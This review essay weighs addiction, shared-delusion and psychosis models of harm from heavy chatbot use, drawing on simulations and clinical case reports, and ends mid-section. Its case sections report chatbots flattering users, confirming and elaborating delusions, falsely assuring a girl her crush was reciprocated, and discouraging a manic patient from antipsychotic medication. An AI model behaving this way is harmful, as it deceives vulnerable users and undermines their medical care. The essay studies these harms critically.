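*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) applies an existing model of internet addiction, in which a person's vulnerabilities combine with their coping style and reduced self-restraint. Under this model, people who are impulsive, in low spirits or bad at regulating their own behaviour should be most at risk. Low mood gives the chatbot more to relieve, and poor self-control makes it harder to stop. Loneliness matters less than in attachment theory, because it is only one of the unpleasant feelings that a chatbot can relieve. A stressed user with plenty of friends could be at as much risk as a lonely one.

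Under the addiction model, the most harmful chatbot features should be those that make rewards instant, endless and easy to customise. Griffiths lists the short gap between bets among the features that keep people playing slot machines. Chatbots also respond within seconds, and they are always available. The University of British Columbia article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* compares chatbots to a genie because they can grant almost any request with little effort, including one for a celebrity who loves the user. *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) adds that ChatGPT may encourage overwork, since finishing tasks quickly is rewarding and can lead people to take on more of them.

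The addiction model predicts that a kind, prompt and always available chatbot will strengthen the habit of using it because it provides reliable relief, whereas attachment theory predicts that this reliability will make users more secure. Under the addiction model, sycophancy and relationship-seeking behaviour do harm only to the extent that users find them rewarding.

Unpredictability may make rewards more attractive. Robinson and Berridge report that rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that always does. Vasiliu describes a proposal that chatbots exploit the same tendency, because users cannot fully predict the next answer and an almost satisfactory one works like a near miss on a slot machine. Vasiliu also says that chatbots, unlike social media, always respond, which is compatible with the proposal because the quality of the replies still varies.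 If the proposal is right, compulsive users should often ask for new versions of the same reply.

Help would consist of time limits, monitoring, therapy and plans to prevent relapse. Robinson and Berridge say that withdrawal fades within days or weeks, but the heightened wanting can last for years. Someone who feels fine after a month without the app might still need to keep its notifications off and plan for bad days. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment specific to chatbots and suggests adapting methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Quitting entirely may be impractical for people who need a chatbot at work.

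### Two heavy users

Two invented users show how the two sets of criteria can give different results. Ruth spends three hours every evening writing an adventure story with ChatGPT. She does well at work, sleeps enough and sees her friends at weekends. Martin talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a night, and his employer has given him a final warning. Both have done this for more than a year. The table shows how a clinician might score them on the components, counting any sign of one as a yes, and on the ICD-11 gaming criteria, applied to chatbot use.

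| Criterion | Ruth | Martin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Six components** | | |
| Salience | Yes: plans the next chapter on the bus | Yes: thinks about the chatbot through every meeting |
| Mood modification | Yes: unwinds with the story | Yes: escapes his dread of work |
| Tolerance | Yes: sessions have grown from one hour to three | Yes: sessions have grown from one hour to six |
| Withdrawal | Yes: is irritable during outages | Yes: is agitated and cannot sleep without it |
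| Conflict | Yes: her partner grumbles about it | Yes: misses deadlines and avoids his family |
| Relapse | Yes: took a month off, then resumed | Yes: has deleted the app four times |
| **ICD-11 gaming criteria** | | |
| Impaired control | No: stops when she has other plans | Yes: cannot stop when he means to |
| Priority over other activities | No: still puts work and friends first | Yes: neglects both |
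| Continuation despite harm | No: has suffered no real harm | Yes: carries on after the warning |
| Significant impairment | No | Yes |

Both users meet the six components, but only Martin meets the ICD-11 criteria. Griffiths would object to how the clinician scored Ruth. In *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'* (2019), he says that his definitions describe harmful behaviour, and he blames questionnaires whose wording leaves out the harm. On his reading, a partner's grumbling would hardly count as conflict, so Ruth would not be addicted.

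The wording of questionnaire items therefore matters a great deal. Vasiliu quotes the item "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". A programmer with a deadline might agree with it because she needs the chatbot for work, just as she needs her laptop.

The ICD-11 criteria have the opposite weakness and can miss people who need help. Martin would not normally have qualified for a diagnosis in his third month, even if he had already been close to losing his job. The delay has some justification, however. Musetti and colleagues cite a study in which 60.4% of participants diagnosed with gaming disorder had a different diagnostic status a year later.

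### Whether chatbot addiction is a valid diagnosis

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, warn against treating intensive or habitual chatbot use as an addiction. They would want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which they argue existing research does not provide. They compare the concern about chatbots to earlier moral panics over new technologies, and fear that the addiction label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

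Researchers based at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction" on the criteria for substance use disorders. Vasiliu, who counts at least seven scales for problematic chatbot use, warns that this can lead to circular reasoning. If researchers take a smartphone addiction scale and replace "smartphone" with "chatbot", some people will score highly, but their scores cannot show that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. Researchers also use the same words for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that some used "dependence" to mean addiction while others used it to mean relying on AI to do one's thinking.

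Griffiths has argued against similar objections to other behavioural addictions. Billieux and others proposed that a behaviour should not count as an addiction if it is a way of coping or if another disorder explains it better. Griffiths replies that these rules would exclude many people with alcoholism, who drink to cope or because they are depressed. He is right that having a reason to escape does not rule out addiction. The other disorder still matters for treatment, because limiting a depressed person's chatbot use may do nothing for the depression.

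Others reply that refusing the label can leave real problems undiagnosed. Chatbots could still be addictive even though most users come to no harm, since Robinson and Berridge report that only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) also compares chatbots to drugs, which many people use without becoming addicted but which destroy the lives of others. Some evidence of impairment has appeared since the critics wrote. According to UBC, research presented at a 2026 conference found addictive patterns of chatbot use that affected some people's daily lives.

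Vasiliu suggests the term "problematic use" when people lose control of their chatbot use, rely on chatbots emotionally, continue despite knowing the harm, and suffer at work, in their studies or socially. This seems the best approach for now. The critics are right that high questionnaire scores cannot establish how many people are addicted, but a clinician can see that Martin is about to lose his job and help him without first deciding whether he has an addiction.

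### What the model leaves out of a bond

The addiction model does not explain why someone would want one particular chatbot. A drinker who cannot get one brand of vodka will usually buy another. One gambler in Griffiths's research described "having a love affair, and it's with a machine whose lights flash", but would probably have accepted a similar machine. But a user who has lost a chatbot persona may refuse a replacement that is just as responsive.

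Vasiliu compares users' grief after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, while attachment theorists would call it separation distress. Researchers could tell the two apart by following users over time. Withdrawal should fade within weeks, and an equally rewarding chatbot should relieve it. Separation distress over a particular persona could last much longer, and a substitute might not help.

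The kind of relationship may also matter more than the time a person spends on it. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters resembling caring sisters and excluded romantic themes. His condition gradually improved over the next ten days. Standard addiction treatment would have focused on the two hours a day, but he kept the chatbot and changed the kind of relationship he had with it. A ten-day improvement in one patient is weak evidence, especially as he was also working hard to manage his own behaviour.

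The surveys that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed show a similar difference. Addictive use correlated with depression, escapism and low self-esteem, while emotional dependence correlated with attachment anxiety and with seeing the chatbot as warm or human. Loneliness correlated with both. People who cannot stop using a chatbot and people who love one may therefore be partly different groups. Most of these surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether these factors came before or after the addictive use or dependence.

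*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* highlights the lasting impression of being understood, which may lead vulnerable users to expect more responsiveness from other people. A checklist of addiction symptoms could record the resulting quarrels but would miss the change in expectations.

The addiction model also does not cover whether what the chatbot says is true. Someone whose chatbot endorses a delusion for ten minutes a day may become seriously ill without losing control of how much they use it.

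## What shared delusion and models of psychosis claim

Shared delusion (folie à deux) and the models of psychosis address how people come to hold false beliefs and why they keep them, two questions the addiction model leaves out.

### Folie à deux between two people

The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret introduced the term *folie à deux* in 1877. According to the case report *Folie a Deux*, they set three conditions. A more active and intelligent person imposes delusions on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is fairly plausible because it draws on shared experiences, hopes and fears. Psychiatrists call the dominant person the primary and the other the secondary. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* summarises the classical account, in which only the primary has an underlying mental illness and the previously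 healthy secondary recovers soon after the two are separated.

*Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* (Shaikh and Lai, 2022) describes a case that seems to fit the shared delusion model. Both twins believed that a "magic man" lived in their bodies and made them weak. When the hospital put them in different units, the secondary's delusions soon disappeared, while the primary's faded slowly on antipsychotic medication. But the secondary was also taking an antipsychotic, so the separation may not have caused her recovery.

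Larger collections of cases fit the classical account less well. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) compares 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005 with 61 from an earlier review. Lasègue and Falret were right about closeness and isolation. Nearly all the recent pairs were relatives or couples, and the reports mentioned social isolation in 64% of the recent cases and 84% of the earlier ones. However, 29% of the recent secondaries and 89% of the earlier ones had illnesses of their own, such as schizophrenia, depression or dementia. Only 8 of the 42 recent secondaries were treated by separation alone. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the primary may only have triggered an illness that the secondary would have developed anyway. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so these percentages may not be typical, but they do show that the secondary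 is not always healthy.

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals treats folie à deux as a separate disorder. DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American manual, called it shared psychotic disorder. *Folie À Trois* reports that DSM-5 dropped this diagnosis and instead mentions "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder" within a residual category. ICD-11 places induced delusional disorder, the WHO's older name for folie à deux, under delusional disorder, according to CISMeF's *Delusional disorder*. Delusional disorder requires delusions that last at least three months and occur outside an episode of depression or mania. A chatbot cannot have delusional disorder, so the DSM-5 wording does not fit its user, and a clinician would have to base any diagnosis on the user's own symptoms.

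### How far the comparison with a chatbot holds

A user and a chatbot resemble the classical pair in some ways. They can talk for hours a day with nobody else present, and the user may come to depend on the chatbot. As the conversation goes on, the chatbot also picks up the user's hopes and fears, and their talk draws on them.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) treats folie à deux as a metaphor, because the chatbot is not a dominant partner with a delusion to pass on, and only the user believes anything. Often the user also introduces the idea. The paper retells press reports of a man who suspected that a receipt for Chinese food contained hidden messages and asked ChatGPT to check it. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis and claimed to find references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

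In the classical account, separation cures only the secondary. The primary stays ill and needs treatment, as one of the twins did. If the user had the delusion first, the user is the primary and the chatbot is the compliant secondary. The comparison therefore predicts that taking the chatbot away would be enough only for users who got the delusion from it.

Disagreement also has different consequences when it comes from a chatbot rather than a person. In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) point out that a human partner who objects may start a quarrel or threaten to leave. A chatbot has nothing at stake, so they think users experience its objections as mere procedure and carry on. Their argument is philosophical, and one could argue the opposite, since a wife who fears losing her husband has a strong reason to go along with his delusion and a chatbot has no such fear. Experiments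 are needed to test whether users take a chatbot's objections seriously.

Brosnahan and Lipińska keep the comparison despite these differences. They think the harm comes from a relationship in which one party supplies the belief and the other keeps confirming it, whether or not the second party believes anything.

### Bidirectional belief amplification

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a loop in which user and chatbot each strengthen the belief the other has just expressed. They call it bidirectional belief amplification. It works roughly as follows:

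1. The user mentions a suspicion, perhaps tentatively.
2. The chatbot, which its training has made agreeable, treats the suspicion as reasonable and restates it in fluent, confident language.
3. The user takes the reply as independent support from a knowledgeable and sympathetic companion. Most people give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, so the suspicion grows stronger.
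4. The user states the suspicion more firmly in the next message. The chatbot generates its reply from the whole conversation, which now contains the firmer version.
5. The reply matches the firmer version, and the cycle repeats.

The user's belief that the chatbot is a friend can grow in the same way, and may then lead the user to withdraw from people who would have questioned the suspicion. When Dohnány and colleagues refer to a chatbot's beliefs, they mean that it can play the part of someone who has them, not that it literally believes anything.

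They tested the idea in a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia. Each began by saying that their colleagues had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The chatbot had one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. Each conversation lasted 10 turns, and another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

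Across 300 conversations, paranoia spread in both directions between user and chatbot. The more paranoid the user's message, the more paranoid the chatbot's reply tended to be (regression coefficient 0.450), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted more paranoia in the user's next message (0.374). The analysis controlled for the pairing of personas, the stage of the conversation and how paranoid each side had already been.

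The simulation is better evidence about chatbots than about people. A language model adapts to the preceding text whether it plays the chatbot or the user, so the simulated user may have become more paranoid for the same reason the chatbot did. A real person might have got bored, phoned a colleague or laughed at the suggestion. The simulation also cannot show whether a belief lasts after the conversation ends, whether it affects sleep or work, or whether people with psychosis respond differently from others. Even the evidence about chatbots is limited, because the researchers assigned the chatbot personas that might plausibly emerge in long conversations but did not show that they do.

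### Why agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

The loop might seem to need a gullible user, but simple probability shows how someone who reasons carefully can be misled. Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a chatbot's agreement, it gives:

odds after = odds before × P(chatbot agrees if the belief is true) / P(chatbot agrees if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that her neighbours are spying on her, or odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, so each agreement doubles her odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 99, or about 24%. After ten they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%.

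Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. If it agrees 80% of the time whether or not the suspicion is true, the two probabilities cancel out, and even a hundred agreements should leave her estimate at 1%.

An occasional objection from the chatbot would not stop her suspicion from growing. Suppose she thinks it agrees with 80% of true suspicions and 40% of false ones. Each agreement still doubles the odds she gives her suspicion, and each objection cuts them to a third. If the chatbot actually agrees eight times out of ten regardless of the truth, she will typically be about 22% confident after ten replies.

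Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations in which the user's opinion can change. The user must choose between two answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. In each round the user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It replies either impartially, by reporting one of them at random, or sycophantically, by making whatever claim best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if the claim is false.

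Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all of them were. In that case the replies contain no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of whichever opinion they expressed first. A chatbot that made false claims at random misled users less often, because its errors did not follow their opinions.

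The researchers then tried two remedies. Allowing the chatbot to report only true evidence helped, but it could still select the evidence that suited the user. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, because they estimated how often it was sycophantic and discounted its replies. They were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to spot. Combining the remedies did not remove the problem. Warned users were more vulnerable to selected true evidence than to false evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

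The word "ideal" in the paper's title needs qualification, because the unwarned users apply Bayes' rule perfectly but are wrong about the chatbot, and even the warned users have to guess how sycophantic it is. All of them also start out giving the false answer a 50% chance, whereas few people would begin by thinking it that likely that their neighbours are spying on them. Chandra and colleagues report that users who start out more confident of the truth are misled less often. Their users also never ask anyone else. Most importantly, these users would change their minds given enough contrary evidence, so the model explains how people become confidently wrong but not why a delusion resists correction.

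*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a similar result mathematically. (This is Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, not the addiction researcher Mark Griffiths.) Suppose 1,000 people each give a theory a 30% chance of being true. About 300 of them propose it to a chatbot, and the other 700 propose rival theories. The chatbot gives each person examples that fit whatever they proposed, and they mistake these for a fair sample. The 300 become more confident in the theory, and the 700 become less confident in it. The proof shows that average confidence in the theory stays at 30%, so the group has learned nothing even though each person has become surer of their own theory.

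Batista and Griffiths also tested this with 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed another sequence. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the unmodified chatbot, about the same as the 8.4% with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. These two chatbots also raised people's confidence by similar amounts. With a chatbot told to flatter people, 11.8% found the rule, which is no worse than with the unmodified one, so the choice of examples may matter more than praise. The task was a five-minute number puzzle, so it provides only limited evidence about delusions.

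### Models of psychosis

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesised that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Augustin and colleagues, he reasoned that the conversations seem real and that few users understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, quote his view that the prior probability of this is "quite high". His hypothesis is about people who are already vulnerable, so it does not imply that chatbots make healthy people psychotic.

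Hudon and Stip begin with the stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, people differ in how vulnerable they are to psychosis because of their genes, early brain development, past trauma and habits of thought. They become ill when stress exceeds what they can cope with, and highly vulnerable people can cope with less. A chatbot can therefore do harm without saying anything false, because a gripping conversation at four in the morning keeps the user awake and agitated. Hudon and Stip suggest measuring how long people use chatbots and how often they use them at night. If the model is right, heavy use should predict symptoms most strongly in people who already have risk factors such as past trauma.

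The aberrant salience model describes how delusions start. Salience means how much something seems to matter. In psychosis, disturbed dopamine signalling is thought to make trivial things feel important, so a stranger's cough or a number plate seems to carry a message. The delusion is the person's attempt to explain that feeling. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* connects this model to chatbots, whose natural replies encourage people to see intentions where there are none. A chatbot can also supply the explanation, as ChatGPT did with the receipt.

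People with psychosis also tend to jump to conclusions, becoming sure of something on little evidence. In the usual test, a researcher draws beads from one of two hidden jars with different mixtures of colours, and the participant says when they have decided which jar it is. People with delusions often decide after only one or two beads. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with psychosis may give new information too much weight relative to what they already believe. In the example of the spying neighbours, a woman who quadrupled the odds after each agreement would be 91% sure after five agreements instead of ten.

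*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) draws on a model by Philippa Garety, Daniel Freeman and colleagues, in which someone who feels anxious or strange searches for a reason. Strong emotion makes them more likely to settle on an external explanation, such as a threat if they are anxious or a special mission if they are elated. Other people normally help to correct such mistakes. A friend might say that they are just exhausted, but isolated people hear fewer of these ordinary explanations. Someone who talks only to a sycophantic chatbot therefore loses a means of reality testing, or checking beliefs against evidence and other people's judgement. Hudon and Stip contrast this kind of conversation with cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, in which the therapist is sympathetic but gently questions the belief.

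In June 2026 the news site Futurism covered a review by Augustin and colleagues under the headline *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026). Their hypothesis, the "amplification spiral", combines three chatbot behaviours: copying the user's way of speaking, producing content tailored to the user's ideas and history, and agreeing without checking. The headline is much bolder than the review. Augustin and colleagues say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. There is evidence for each behaviour, but nobody has shown that the three combine to produce delusions.

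The hypothesis is still useful because it separates agreeing with a belief from adding to it. A chatbot that agrees a receipt looks odd is sycophantic, but one that links the receipt to an intelligence agency also gives the user something new to believe. If Augustin and colleagues are right, chatbots that elaborate on beliefs should do more damage than those that only agree, and a test that measures only agreement would miss part of the danger.

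Carlbring and Andersson (2025) doubt that any of this requires a new explanation. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, they note that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. A chatbot's presence in someone's delusion is therefore not enough reason to blame it. But Carlbring and Andersson also accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking.

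*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* acknowledges that the vulnerability may also come before the heavy chatbot use. Tong and colleagues think the reported cases probably include several different conditions: psychotic illnesses in which AI merely provides the theme, episodes triggered by AI-related stress, mood disorders such as mania, and strongly held ideas that fall short of psychosis. The existing reports cannot reliably distinguish them. The literature is also mostly theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

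### Where the predictions diverge

The table shows what each account implies if taken literally. Belief amplification has its own column because its predictions differ from those of classical folie à deux, even though Dohnány and colleagues use "folie à deux" in their paper's title.

| | Classical folie à deux | Belief amplification | Models of psychosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is at risk | Dependent and isolated people, even if healthy | People who trust the chatbot and rarely check with anyone else | People with existing vulnerability, especially when short of sleep |
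| Which chatbot behaviours do harm | Passing on a delusion within a close relationship | Agreeing, elaborating and selecting evidence that suits the user | Anything that adds stress, keeps the user awake or confirms strange meanings |
| What helps | Separation | Honest disagreement and other sources of information | Treating the illness, restoring sleep and renewing contact with people |

The accounts differ on whether a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional. In the classical account of folie à deux, it can if the person is dependent and isolated enough, but many people who adopted someone else's delusion had illnesses of their own, which counts against this. Belief amplification implies that almost anyone could become confidently wrong, but not necessarily psychotic. The stress-vulnerability model predicts that people with little vulnerability will usually stay well. This is hard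 to refute, because if a user with no psychiatric history becomes psychotic, the model's defenders can always say the vulnerability was hidden. A fair test would measure risk factors such as family history before people start using chatbots heavily.

Augustin and colleagues adopt a distinction between chatbots as "amplifiers", which worsen existing symptoms, and as "catalysts", which bring on new ones in previously healthy people. They think the catalyst cases may have more in common with conspiracy theories and cults than with schizophrenia. If so, these users should seldom hear voices or show disorganised thinking. Checking this will require psychiatric assessments, since much of what is known about users' histories comes from the users themselves or the press.

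Only classical folie à deux requires a close bond. DSM-IV specified that the delusion develops within a close relationship. Belief amplification requires trust, which may be trust in an expert rather than in a friend. Dohnány and colleagues think that emotional closeness makes users less sceptical, but they cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of mind better than seeing it as conscious. In the models of psychosis, a bond matters mainly if it makes the user lose sleep or replaces other people. Researchers could test whether a bond is necessary by comparing a warm chatbot with an impersonal one that agrees just as often. If both strengthen false beliefs equally, the bond is not the cause.

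The accounts also differ on whether taking the chatbot away is enough. In the classical account, separation is enough for someone who caught the delusion from a partner, but not for someone who had it first. In models of psychosis, separation should remove a source of stress but not cure an illness already under way. In the Bayesian account, separation stops false evidence from accumulating but leaves the evidence the user has already accepted. The woman who reached 91% would stay there until she learned that the chatbot agreed regardless of the truth, and should then return to 1%. A user with a firm delusion might instead decide that the company had forced the chatbot to deny what it knew.

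## Case reports and hospital records

Several doctors have published accounts of patients who became psychotic while using a chatbot heavily. These accounts are better than press stories for testing the frameworks, because a doctor has examined the patient, asked about drugs and family history, and sometimes read the chat log. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous warns that press reports may leave out facts such as a family history of schizophrenia. A case report can count against a claim that something never happens, but it can't show how common a harm is or what would have happened without the chatbot.

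### Four patients

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital confused and feverish. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no psychiatric history.

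| | Man in his thirties | Girl of 13 | Woman of 26 | Man in his twenties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier mental illness | None | Anxiety and depressive symptoms, with suicidal thoughts | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | None |
| Family history | None known | Mood disorder | Anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder | None |
| Drugs and medicines | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | Energy drinks | Prescribed stimulant and antidepressant | No drug use |
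| Sleep | About 5 hours over six nights | Total insomnia for a week | A "36-hour sleep deficit", then another sleepless night | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Other strains | Work stress, gambling debts, a parent's death | Probable virus, past bullying, schoolwork, romantic rejection | Brother's death three years earlier | Master's thesis |
| Diagnosis | Substance-induced mania with psychosis | Bipolar disorder | Unspecified psychosis, possibly bipolar disorder | Mania with delusions |
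| Outcome | Recovered after two hospital stays | Mania ended within three weeks, depression followed | Recovered, relapsed three months later, recovered again | Well and working seven months after discharge |

Doctors diagnosed or suspected mania in all four patients. This fits poorly with the belief amplification account, in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens a tentative suspicion, because someone in a manic state is already elated, talkative and sure of themselves. In the editorial *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard doubts that reinforcing false beliefs is the main way a chatbot could bring on mania. He suggests it could instead boost the user's mood and self-esteem, keep pace with racing thoughts, intensify an unusually strong sex drive, or keep the user from sleeping.

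### Two patients with strong rival explanations

The man in his thirties gave his doctors the transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o. The conversation began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it. He asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", whether he had created a parallel universe and whether his insights could make him a billionaire.

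Some of ChatGPT's advice was sensible. It told him not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it mostly encouraged him, and it suggested ways to promote and brand his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care", and so treated his question as evidence that he was well. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug.

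The transcript matches part of the belief amplification account, since the patient supplied the grand ideas and ChatGPT elaborated on them. Shah and Morrin found no sign in the transcript that he had asked for such support, although he may have done so in another chat. But they consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode, and lack of sleep alone can also cause mania. The chatbot's influence is easier to see in his refusal of treatment, though manic patients often refuse medication without any encouragement. Treatment also went poorly for a 19-year-old described in Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*.

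The hospital wrote "no ChatGPT" into the man's care plan. His grandiose ideas faded over two weeks, but he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping normally and no longer using drugs, so nobody can tell how much the restriction helped. The restriction stayed in place when he went home, but he was mildly manic at the start of a second, private hospital stay, which suggests that ChatGPT was not sustaining the mania. He later recovered even though he had stopped taking olanzapine.

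He also entered the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is only an informal comparison, because the second model had presumably not seen the long conversation that preceded the prompt. Drugs also complicate other reports. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes an "artificial intelligence psychosis" alongside a substance-induced one.

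The girl's illness had even more possible causes. For a week she had had cold symptoms, no sleep and confusion that came and went. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and believed that other people could hear her thoughts. Her parents took her phone away and found that she had sent thousands of messages to a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

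Confusion that comes and goes with a fever can be a sign of delirium, a disturbance of the brain caused by physical illness. Her doctors looked for a physical disease and found none, although Aquilina thinks she probably had a virus. The later depression and the family history of mood disorder suggest bipolar disorder, which might have appeared that year regardless of her phone use. The voices also fit an ordinary psychotic illness better than the catalyst cases that Augustin and colleagues describe, in which voices should be rare.

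Of the four patients, she most resembles the users that attachment theory and parasocial research describe. She was lonely, and she said later that she "would stay up at night for 5 hours" talking to the chatbot, which was "like a replacement friend". The bond may have harmed her by depriving her of sleep, as the stress-vulnerability model would predict. The sleeplessness could also have been an early sign of mania, and she may have talked to the chatbot because she was already awake. Aquilina's account dates the first messages but not the first sleepless nights, so it doesn't show which came first.

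### A relapse with a less agreeable chatbot

The 26-year-old woman worked in medicine and understood how language models work. After a long stretch on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She pressed it to "unlock" information about him and to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT told a woman that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. It also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming available. It later told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

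Classical folie à deux doesn't fit, because the idea was hers and ChatGPT at first contradicted part of it. Belief amplification fits better. Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusion to form. Attachment theory can explain why she asked, since people search for an attachment figure they have lost, but not why the search became a delusion. Her case also suggests that disclaimers and lessons about AI may not prevent such delusions, because she had had both.

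Her relapse is more informative than her first episode. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

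Pierre and colleagues say that these delusions arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which supports the view that its role was more coincidental than causal. Under the stress-vulnerability model, lost sleep, a stimulant and the lack of an antipsychotic would be enough to explain the relapse. However, the first episode may have made the second more likely. The idea that her brother had survived digitally was already familiar, so she may have needed less support to believe it again. A single case can't show whether she would have become ill the first time if the chatbot had disagreed more firmly.

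### A student with no known vulnerability

The man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. He gradually moved on to deeply personal matters, starting with advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. He also had delusions of reference, meaning he saw personal messages in unrelated events. ChatGPT consistently reinforced his beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them.

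He had no physical illness, had not used drugs and had no relatives with mental illness. He went into hospital voluntarily, though staff gave him benzodiazepines (sedatives) against his will. The mania and delusions gradually faded after he was discharged.

Munkholm and Østergaard say the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. This goes further than Østergaard's 2023 hypothesis, which concerned people already prone to psychosis. The order of events also supports their interpretation, since the student started using ChatGPT heavily for ordinary academic work, not because he was elated.

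The episode could also have been the start of bipolar disorder, which often begins with mania in early adulthood in someone who has never been ill. Many people who develop it have no affected relatives. His growing excitement could have made the conversations more personal, rather than the conversations causing the excitement. Seven healthy months are encouraging, but too few to rule out the disorder. If he has another episode when no chatbot is involved, the case for blaming ChatGPT will be much weaker.

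### Which patients appear in the records

Published cases may not be typical, so researchers have also studied hospital records. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States searched the records of everyone who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The search covered 215,712 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), which summarises their paper in JAMA Psychiatry.

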